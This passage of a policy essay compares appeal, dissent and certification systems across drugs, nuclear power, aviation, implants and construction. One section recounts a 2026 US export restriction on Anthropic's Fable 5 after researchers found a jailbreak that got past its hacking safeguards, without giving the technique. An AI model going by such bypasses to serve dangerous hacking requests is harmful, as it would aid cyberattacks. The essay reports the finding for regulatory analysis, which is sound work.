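A committee of national experts at the European Medicines Agency advises the European Commission on whether to approve a drug. A company that gets a negative opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from the opinion to submit its grounds. The committee then has 60 days to re-examine its opinion. Two different members lead the second review, but the whole committee votes again, and it may use only the data that existed at the time of its first opinion.

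In July 2024 the European Medicines Agency's human medicines committee rejected lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it judged the benefit too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, after re-examination, it recommended the drug for a narrower group that excluded patients with two copies of a gene that raises this risk. The company got much of what it wanted, and no one had to show that the committee's first opinion about the original group was wrong.

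Britain's HSE has an independent challenge panel for businesses that think an inspector's advice is wrong or goes beyond what the risk requires. The business must first raise the matter with the inspector and the inspector's manager. The panel doesn't hear appeals against formal enforcement notices, which go to a tribunal.

Appeals against private certifiers are less well defined. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to give reasons when they suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate, and Holistic AI's *Article 44* reproduces the rule that an appeal procedure against their decisions "shall be available". The article sets no time limit and doesn't specify who hears the appeal. Under the usual international standard for product certifiers, someone at the same firm can hear it if they had no part in the original decision. Article 44 covers certificates issued as well as those refused,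 which might let an outsider challenge an approval, but it doesn't specify who may appeal.

### Dissent within the regulator

Staff who have read all the evidence may be the first to notice their managers' mistakes. At the NRC, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion" against an agency decision. A three-person panel, with one member chosen from the employee's nominees, reviews the opinion, and a senior manager then decides. The employee can appeal to the head of the NRC's staff or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

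Michael Peck, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a formal dissent, called a differing professional opinion, in 2013. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner had shown it was safe. An NRC panel concluded that the staff had compared the faults with a suitable benchmark, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running throughout. Peck received a written technical answer, which the public could read.

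The FDA had a similar dispute over approving eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, decided to approve it over her reviewers' objections. One of them, Ellis Unger, appealed, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, let her decision stand. Woodcock and Unger disagreed partly about method, since the case for the drug relied on a very small rise in a muscle protein. They also disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept when patients had no other treatment, which no laboratory result could have settled.

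### Challenges from outside

The NRC offers outsiders an unusually full hearing. Under its long-standing rules, people who live near a proposed reactor generally have 60 days from a public notice to ask for one. They must identify a specific error or omission in the application. A licensing board, typically one lawyer and two technical experts, hears the case, and either side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court.

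Licensing boards can change the outcome. In January 1984 one of them refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it had lost confidence in the contractors' quality control. After more inspections and hearings, the board authorised the licence that October. The refusal could be seen as an expensive mistake, because the plant turned out to be sound, or as worthwhile, because nobody could have known that without the extra checks.

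Few outsiders can mount such a case, because they need lawyers and engineers and US law forbids the NRC to pay their costs. In a 2025 order on nuclear licensing, President Trump told the commission to streamline the hearings. Critics of an approved drug may not get a court hearing. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it didn't prescribe the drug and couldn't show that the rules had harmed them.

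### Rulings that bind for the time being

British builders used to wait years for courts to settle payment disputes, and a subcontractor could go bankrupt in the meantime. Since 1998, either side of most construction contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The contract must include a timetable for appointing the adjudicator and handing over the dispute within seven days. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide, or 42 if the party that brought the dispute agrees. Both sides must obey the decision until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement replaces it.

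Courts enforce these decisions even when they are plainly wrong. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000), an adjudicator mistakenly awarded about £208,000 to a subcontractor that actually owed Bouygues money. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was binding because the adjudicator had answered the right question, though incorrectly. But the court didn't make Bouygues pay at once, because the subcontractor was insolvent and Bouygues would probably never have got its money back.

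Construction adjudication depends on the loser being able to recover its losses later, which is often impossible in safety disputes. In the earlier example, a safe product brings a benefit of 1, an unsafe one does harm of 4, and approval requires a 0.80 probability that the product is safe. Suppose those totals cover ten years and an interim ruling lasts for one. If benefit and harm both build up evenly and stop on withdrawal, a year of approval brings a benefit of 0.1 if the product is safe and harm of 0.4 if it is unsafe, so the required probability is still 0.80. But an unsafe AI model that anyone can download may do the full harm of 4, because nobody can recall the copies. Interim approval then requires a probability of 4/4.1, or about 0.98.

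Wrongful refusals are usually easier to undo than wrongful approvals, but the exceptions are serious. A patient may die before the final ruling, or a small company may run out of money.

In Britain, a Health and Safety Executive inspector can serve an improvement notice, which gives a company time to fix a fault, or a prohibition notice, which stops dangerous work. The company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal lifts it.

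In 2013 inspectors prohibited the use of corroded stairways to the helideck on one of Chevron's North Sea installations. Their decision was reasonable, but Chevron sent the metal to a laboratory, and tests showed it was strong enough. A tribunal cancelled the notice, and in 2018 the Supreme Court confirmed that tribunals can use evidence that the inspector didn't have at the time.

A fast interim ruling suits safety disputes if it can keep a product off the market or allow limited use, but can't order an irreversible full release. Companies also need protection from temporary bans that never end, so a ban could lapse after a fixed time unless the regulator has given its reasons and an independent panel has found evidence to support them.

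### The restriction of Claude Fable

The United States tried a temporary ban without such protections in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. It gave Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of trusted partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and the government learned of it.

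On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

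Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. In it, Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

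Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for that risk, but it found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model itself.

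The administration argued that the matter was urgent. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends stopping the export before settling the technical merits.

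Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said this kind of letter didn't need review by other departments.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers could easily check it.

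On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. The company also promised to address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*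 (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

### What review Anthropic could have had

The export rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* give anyone directly harmed by a BIS action 45 days to appeal to the under secretary. The under secretary must give reasons within "a reasonable time", and the decision is final. An appeal doesn't suspend the action unless the under secretary agrees. The under secretary in this case was Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own superior, and it isn't clear that the procedure covers such a letter.

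Courts also offered little recourse. Civic Source's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts most export control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their powers, which is harder than arguing that a decision was unreasonable.

Legion LegalTech, an American software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, so its suit never produced a ruling on whether the shutdown order was legal.

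The Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considered this episode worse, because a licensing law would at least require published reasons and a chance to appeal. In an earlier article, it asked why other developers' models with similar abilities faced no such order.

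The need for speed is a fair reason for the government to have acted on 12 June before debating the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the government had still published no technical findings when it lifted the controls 18 days later. Kessler's testimony partly answers the charge that there was no expert assessment, but outsiders can't judge that assessment without seeing it.

### What a dispute body could decide

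Much of the argument over Fable was about the narrow factual question of whether the jailbreak gave users anything that other public models didn't. A few experts with access to the models and Amazon's report could probably have answered it within days. They would have needed to decide much faster than a construction adjudicator, who has 28 days, because the restriction lasted less time than that.

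Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions on 18 June. They asked what tests supported the decision, who had carried them out, whether other models had the same ability, whether the developer had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. The full list, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, would make a good outline for a dispute body's public record. A panel could examine secret evidence in private and publish its conclusions without disclosing it. Export rules already allow the government to show classified material to a judge alone.

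The EU's Data Act provides a working template in its rules for disputes over access to data. Prighter's *Article 10* sets out the procedure. Member states certify dispute settlement bodies that are impartial and expert. Each side sees the other's submissions, and the body must give a written decision with reasons within 90 days. It publishes yearly figures on outcomes and delays, which would help show whether it favoured one side. But its decisions bind only parties that agreed beforehand to be bound, so a safety regulator could ignore an unwelcome ruling unless the law required it to respond.

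A dispute body couldn't have settled how much risk from Fable to accept. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that scores jailbreaks on four things: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Experts can usefully debate each score, but the decision about what score justifies taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people belongs to the legislature or regulator, as with delegated assessments. They should set that threshold in advance so that the dispute body can apply it.

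Some disputes will involve both what the evidence shows and how much risk is acceptable, as the eteplirsen case did. The panel could then report what the evidence shows and how uncertain it is, and leave the regulator to explain publicly why it accepts or rejects the remaining risk.

### Delay, money and one-sided appeals

A company may appeal a ban simply to postpone it. Keeping the ban in force during the appeal removes that incentive but gives the regulator less reason to hurry, so both sides need deadlines.

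Companies with money can pay for new analyses and experienced lawyers, and can afford to lose. The Data Act partly corrects for this. In certain disputes between a user and the company that holds the data, the company pays all the fees and the user's reasonable expenses if it loses, and the user normally doesn't have to reimburse the company if it wins. A similar rule for safety could let a small developer challenge a large auditor, or a residents' group challenge a reactor.

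The more serious problem is that applicants rarely appeal decisions in their favor. RAPS (2015) lists the FDA's examples of decisions suitable for formal dispute resolution, and every one is a refusal or a hold. If a dispute body hears only these cases, the only new mistake it can introduce is letting an unsafe product through.

Suppose a regulator assesses 1,000 products, half of them safe, and misjudges 16 per cent of each group, as in the earlier example with a pass mark of 50. Everyone entitled to appeal does so, and the dispute body judges 90 per cent of cases correctly, whatever the regulator decided. A wrongful approval counts as a loss of 4 and a wrongful refusal as a loss of 1.

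| | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| Appeals against refusals only | 122 | 8 | 496 |
| Appeals against refusals and approvals | 50 | 50 | 250 |

If the dispute body hears only appeals against refusals, the number of mistakes falls from 160 to 130 but the public is worse off, even though the body is more accurate than the regulator. The dispute body could avoid this by reversing a refusal only when the evidence of a mistake is strong.

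The body could also hear challenges to approvals, although outsiders seldom have the evidence to bring them. Dissenting staff often do, so the body could take cases from them too. It could also re-examine a random sample of unchallenged approvals, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated one pollution reading in five.

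## How reliance on one certificate can let a single error spread

Appeals and random re-checks can correct a safety finding, but usually nobody looks at a finding again. Airlines, surgeons, builders and foreign governments treat the certificate as settled and base their own decisions on it. A certificate can therefore become what engineers call a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown brings down everything that depends on it.

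### What the FAA knew about the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus by updating its 737 rather than designing a new aircraft. It mounted larger engines further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could tilt the tailplane and push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

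The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Democratic congressional staff later obtained Boeing's internal records and described them in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to the records, Boeing employees worried in 2013 that presenting the MCAS software as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing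 system called speed trim. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA accepted the plan.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, pilots should recognize and react to such a fault in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

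Boeing denies hiding anything and told the committee that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, by name and as a new system. That may well be true, but the FAA could know that MCAS existed without knowing what it could do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft and didn't consistently update its safety documents when the design changed.

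The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In a draft review from February 2019, FAA staff also found no breach by Boeing. The certificate showed that the aircraft complied with the regulations, and airlines and passengers took it to mean that the aircraft was safe.

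The assessors who failed here were the Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated much of the work. The watchdog found that the arrangement didn't make them independent enough, and the joint review heard of undue pressure on them. The joint review still considered delegation safe if the regulator stays closely involved. An auditor from outside Boeing might have done better, but only with access to the company's test records, because the auditor would not have learned of the 10-second test from the file Boeing sent to the FAA.

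### Foreign approvals of the 737 MAX

Other countries' regulators had the legal power to examine the aircraft themselves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it in the same month as the FAA, under an agreement that left most of the checking to the Americans. EASA concentrated on the changes that Boeing and the FAA had pointed out, such as the engines, the wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. MCAS wasn't among them, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved.

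Transport Canada asked about MCAS in 2016. One of its directors, David Turnbull, later told a parliamentary inquiry that approving the aircraft had been correct given the information available. An engineer from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney Canada said that looking for a risk that neither the aircraft's manufacturer nor the first regulator had raised was like looking for a needle in a haystack.

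Canadian test pilots found two other problems on a flight in November 2016, one with the aircraft's behaviour near a stall and the other with the autopilot, which made the aircraft climb unexpectedly. Transport Canada sent the FAA a "concern paper" about each, then approved the aircraft in June 2017 with both unresolved, to avoid delaying deliveries to Canadian airlines. According to the House of Commons TRAN Committee's *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Accidents*, officials said such papers are common and don't necessarily indicate a serious danger. The committee still recommended that Canada resolve all significant concerns before approving an aircraft.

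Brazil's regulator, ANAC, did notice MCAS. Its evaluation, published in January 2018, required pilots to train on the system before any Brazilian airline could fly the aircraft. So a foreign authority could find part of the problem before the crashes. But the training didn't change the design, and American pilots didn't learn that MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash.

| Authority | Approval | Treatment of MCAS before the crashes | Grounding |
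|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | March 2017 | Accepted it as a change to an existing system | 13 March 2019 |
| EASA | March 2017 | Concentrated on other changes | 12 March 2019 |
| Transport Canada | June 2017 | Asked about it | 13 March 2019 |
| ANAC | Evaluation published January 2018 | Required training | 13 March 2019 |

### The decision to ground the aircraft

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines which existing procedure pilots should use if the nose kept dropping. EASA adopted the instruction the same day. In December the FAA estimated that, without a repair to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. It assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. The Ethiopian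 Airlines crash came three months after the estimate.

This time other countries didn't wait for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the day after the crash, and the EU, Britain, Australia and Singapore had followed by the 12th. That evening the FAA still said it had no basis to ground the aircraft. It did so the next afternoon, after new satellite data and a part from the wreckage linked the two crashes. Airlines outside the United States operated 313 of the 387 aircraft in service, so foreign authorities could keep most of the fleet on the ground whatever the FAA decided.

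Those two days probably saved few lives by themselves. The crashes were 132 days apart, and at that rate the chance of another crash in any two days was about 1.5 per cent. Foreign regulators' independence mattered more in the following 20 months, when EASA did its own review of the flight controls. It found that a failure in a single bundle of wires could also move the tailplane without a command, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

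The FAA also asked a team of independent experts to evaluate the new version of MCAS, as its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes. Even so, Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the recertification. In a later audit, covered in AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), the Transportation Department's inspector general called the FAA's efforts to resolve Boeing's production problems "not effective". In September 2025 the FAA still let Boeing resume issuing the final certificates for some new 737 MAXs, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors.

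### PIP breast implants

Foreign regulators trusted the FAA's finding on the 737 MAX, and the FAA had trusted Boeing's account of its software. A certifier is in an even weaker position when the maker is committing fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, that it filled its breast implants with medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

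According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling staff to hide the evidence before these visits. French inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A British expert group found in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but it found no evidence that the gel posed a serious long-term danger.

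Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to find out. The court also held that the law existed partly to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages from a notified body. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

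French courts took years to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021, 11 years after inspectors had discovered the gel. When a penalty is this uncertain and this late, a certifier has little reason to do more than the law requires.

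The third-party auditor was the part that failed, although the law required very little of it. Unlike the independent adviser on the Nimrod, TÜV Rheinland reviewed the documents, but the documents described a different product from the one PIP was making. EU law now requires surprise visits, which address that weakness directly. Comparing purchases of approved gel with the number of implants sold would also address it.

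Better information sharing might also have helped. In 2000 the FDA inspected the same factory because PIP wanted to sell an implant filled with salt water, and it sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing controls. The letter didn't concern the silicone gel, but it would have given any certifier who read it a reason to look more closely.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In its final report, published in September 2024, the official inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick described a series of organizations that had each accepted somebody else's paperwork.

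| Organization | What it relied on | What it missed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| British Board of Agrément, which certified the panels | Test results that the manufacturer, Arconic, chose to supply | Much worse results for panels folded into "cassettes", the form used on the tower |
| Building Research Establishment, which tested the insulation | A test wall that the manufacturer, Celotex, had fitted with extra fire-resistant boards | Any mention of those boards in its report |
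| Designers and contractors | Certificates, marketing material and one another | Whether the whole wall was safe |
| The council's building control department | The designers' plans and the products' paperwork | That the finished wall broke the building regulations |

The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed how dangerous its cassettes were. It concluded that the manufacturers' dishonesty had succeeded in large part because the British Board of Agrément was incompetent and willing to accommodate customers. It also criticised UKAS, the national accreditation body, for a lack of rigour in its checks on certifiers.

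Exova, the fire safety adviser, had written that the refurbishment would not make a fire more likely to spread up the outside of the building. It promised to confirm this in a later version of its report but never produced one, and nobody on the project insisted on seeing it. The council's overworked surveyor also missed the problem, and the council issued a completion certificate in 2016.

Grenfell had many third-party auditors, and they failed. Another one reading the same certificates would probably have made the same mistake. The project needed someone who could demand every test result, including the bad ones, and who would then assess the wall as a whole.

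Moore-Bick recommended a single construction regulator that would certify products itself. Manufacturers would have to give it their full testing history, and each certificate would include the supporting test results. In February 2025 the government accepted 49 of the inquiry's 58 recommendations in full and nine in principle. It agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, because the regulator would be supervising its own work. The government instead proposed stricter oversight of private testers and certifiers.

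The government's objection is reasonable, but under its plan manufacturers still pay their certifiers. That makes it more important to publish all the test results, so that a designer or a rival company can spot what a certifier has overlooked.

### Europe's shortage of notified bodies

After the PIP scandal, the EU tried to make certification of medical devices more demanding. Its 2017 regulation required every notified body to reapply for designation under stricter rules, and manufacturers to replace their certificates issued under the old law. Those certificates would expire by May 2024 at the latest.

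By January 2023 only 36 notified bodies had qualified, fewer than under the old law. When the European Commission proposed a delay that month, it counted 22,793 old certificates, of which 17,095 would expire in the first five months of 2024. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 new certificates. The notified bodies expected to have issued around 7,000 by the deadline. Old and new certificates don't correspond exactly, but thousands of devices were clearly going to become illegal to sell, even if no one doubted their safety.

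Doctors warned that some manufacturers would stop making devices for small groups of patients, such as babies with heart defects, rather than pay to certify them again. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for recertification to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if manufacturers applied for new certificates in time. Hospitals kept their supplies, but devices certified under the rules that had failed to stop PIP could stay on sale for years longer.

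In this case the auditors were too few, rather than lenient or absent, and the law gave a device that needed their certificate no other route to market. The EU could have avoided much of the problem by not setting an expiry date for the old certificates until it had enough notified bodies.

### The 2025 shutdown of the US government

A government shutdown can also stop a regulator from accepting new applications. The US government shut down for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, because Congress had not agreed on a budget. The FDA kept reviewing applications it already had, using fees it had collected earlier. But it had no legal authority to collect fees for the new financial year, so it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee, including those for most new drugs and medical devices.

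At the previous year's rate, companies would have sent the FDA about 455 applications for 510(k) clearance during the 43-day shutdown. Some saw the shutdown coming and applied early, so the number of delayed applications was probably lower. The FAA also sent thousands of staff home, yet it approved an increase in Boeing's production of the 737 MAX during the shutdown. Officials can evidently continue some approvals if they have the money or treat the work as essential.

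Outside reviewers could have kept part of the system open during the shutdown. Device makers who use them for a 510(k) application pay the reviewer and owe the FDA no fee, so the ban on collecting fees did not have to stop these applications. But few makers use outside reviewers, and the FDA still has to make the final decision. Letting the FDA collect fees during the shutdown would have helped many more companies.

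### Riegel v. Medtronic

Most of these failures would matter less if an injured person could still sue the maker. In the United States, FDA approval can bar such lawsuits. In 1996 a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery with a Medtronic balloon catheter when the balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency heart surgery. The doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the pressure on its label, which also advised against using the catheter in an artery like Riegel's. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

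The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2008, eight to one. A 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones for medical devices. The court held that a jury's verdict under state law counts as such a requirement if the device has been through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding procedure. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such review, compared with about 20 on a 510(k) application. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal rules, but this is difficult to prove without the company's internal records.

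Justice Antonin Scalia argued for the majority that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped. Friedman's complaint about drug regulators was similar. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' right to sue, since it had passed the 1976 law to protect them after a contraceptive device injured thousands of women. The next year, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue over a drug label the FDA had approved. FDA approval can therefore protect the maker of a heart catheter from a lawsuit but not the maker of a pill.

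The FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, as a change to an earlier product, without a new clinical trial. By the time Medtronic withdrew them in 2007, about 268,000 patients had received one and some leads had fractured. A federal appeals court threw out patients' claims in 2010 because of *Riegel*. Medtronic had by then agreed to pay $268 million to settle thousands of claims, so the threat of lawsuits hadn't disappeared.

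According to Shavell's analysis, regulation and liability usually work best together when both are imperfect, and *Riegel* removes much of the liability for some of the riskiest devices. The ruling is easier to defend if the FDA rarely makes mistakes and courts often do. But the FDA decides before a device goes on sale, while a court can also consider what happened to patients afterwards.

No third-party auditor took part in approving Riegel's catheter, and adding one would not have replaced the lawsuit. A patient's lawyer can force a company to hand over internal documents and can win compensation. An auditor with a legal right to those documents after approval could also force the company to hand them over, but could not win compensation for the patient.

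### The case for a single gatekeeper

The Grenfell Tower fire is a strong argument against having more organizations check every product. So many firms and public bodies had some responsibility for the wall that each could believe another had checked it, and the inquiry took seven years to establish who had done what. When a single regulator is in charge, it is clear who is responsible for a mistake. For example, Congress identified the FAA's mistakes over the 737 MAX and changed the law within two years of the second crash.

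Having several certifiers also makes it easier for a maker to find a lenient one. If each of five certifiers has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous product, a maker that can try them all has a 41 per cent chance of getting it passed. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with serious flaws and found a European notified body willing to approve it. For decades, builders in England could choose between the local council and private inspectors who competed for their business. The Grenfell inquiry saw a conflict of interest in this and recommended that the government consider a national authority instead.

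Checking everything twice also takes a lot of work. Certifying the Airbus A220 took about 160,000 hours, according to the Canadian inquiry, and several witnesses warned that abandoning mutual recognition would badly hurt Canada's own aircraft industry. When EASA's engineers repeat the FAA's routine tests, they have less time to examine something like MCAS.

The FDA's handling of thalidomide is a famous success for a single gatekeeper. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, which was already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety despite pressure from the company. Doctors in other countries then linked the drug to birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. If the company could have chosen another reviewer, it would probably have found one who approved the drug. But Kelsey could protect Americans only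 because the United States didn't have to accept West Germany's decision. The case therefore supports having a single gatekeeper within a country, but it is a poor argument for having one for the whole world.

Since October 2023, developers of high-rise flats in England have had to use one public body, the Building Safety Regulator, instead of choosing who inspects their work. This stopped developers from shopping around for an inspector, but it created a queue. The regulator aimed to decide on plans for new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many developers waited several times as long. It responded by sending batches of applications to outside engineering firms for assessment, but kept the final decision.

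## When a second assessor reduces error

A second assessor can reduce wrongful approvals if both must approve a product, or wrongful refusals if one approval is enough. Suppose two assessors each pass 10 per cent of unsafe products and refuse 5 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, of unsafe products get through. But only 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, of safe products get both approvals, so the other 9.75 per cent are refused. If one approval is enough, the assessors stop an unsafe product only when both refuse it. They both refuse 0.90 × 0.90, or 81 per cent, of unsafe products, so 19 per cent get through. They both refuse only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of safe products.

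### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares these two rules as ways of organizing an economy. In a hierarchy, a junior bureau sends the projects it approves to a senior bureau, which makes the final decision. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another. If a project has probability *p* of passing one assessor, it passes a hierarchy with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*². The gap, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is widest when *p* is one half, so the choice of rule matters most for products that divide opinion.

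A maker that can try another certifier after a refusal is in effect dealing with a polyarchy. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added a third form, the committee, in which a set number of members must agree. The table includes a committee of three that approves a product on two votes. The table's last column assumes 1,000 products, half of them safe, and again counts a wrongful approval as a loss of 4 and a wrongful refusal as 1.

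| Rule | Unsafe products that pass | Safe products refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 10% | 5% | 225 |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 9.75% | 69 |
| Either of two may approve | 19% | 0.25% | 381 |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% | 60 |

The committee makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single assessor does. Its third member needs to assess a product only when the first two disagree, which would happen for about 14 per cent of these products.

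Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy, where either assessor can approve, does better relative to a hierarchy, where both must approve, when more of the projects are good. With the error rates and losses used here, letting either assessor approve has the lower expected loss only if more than 88 per cent of the products submitted are safe. The expected loss with one assessor is always exactly halfway between those of the two rules, so one assessor is never the best of the three options unless the second review is too slow or expensive.

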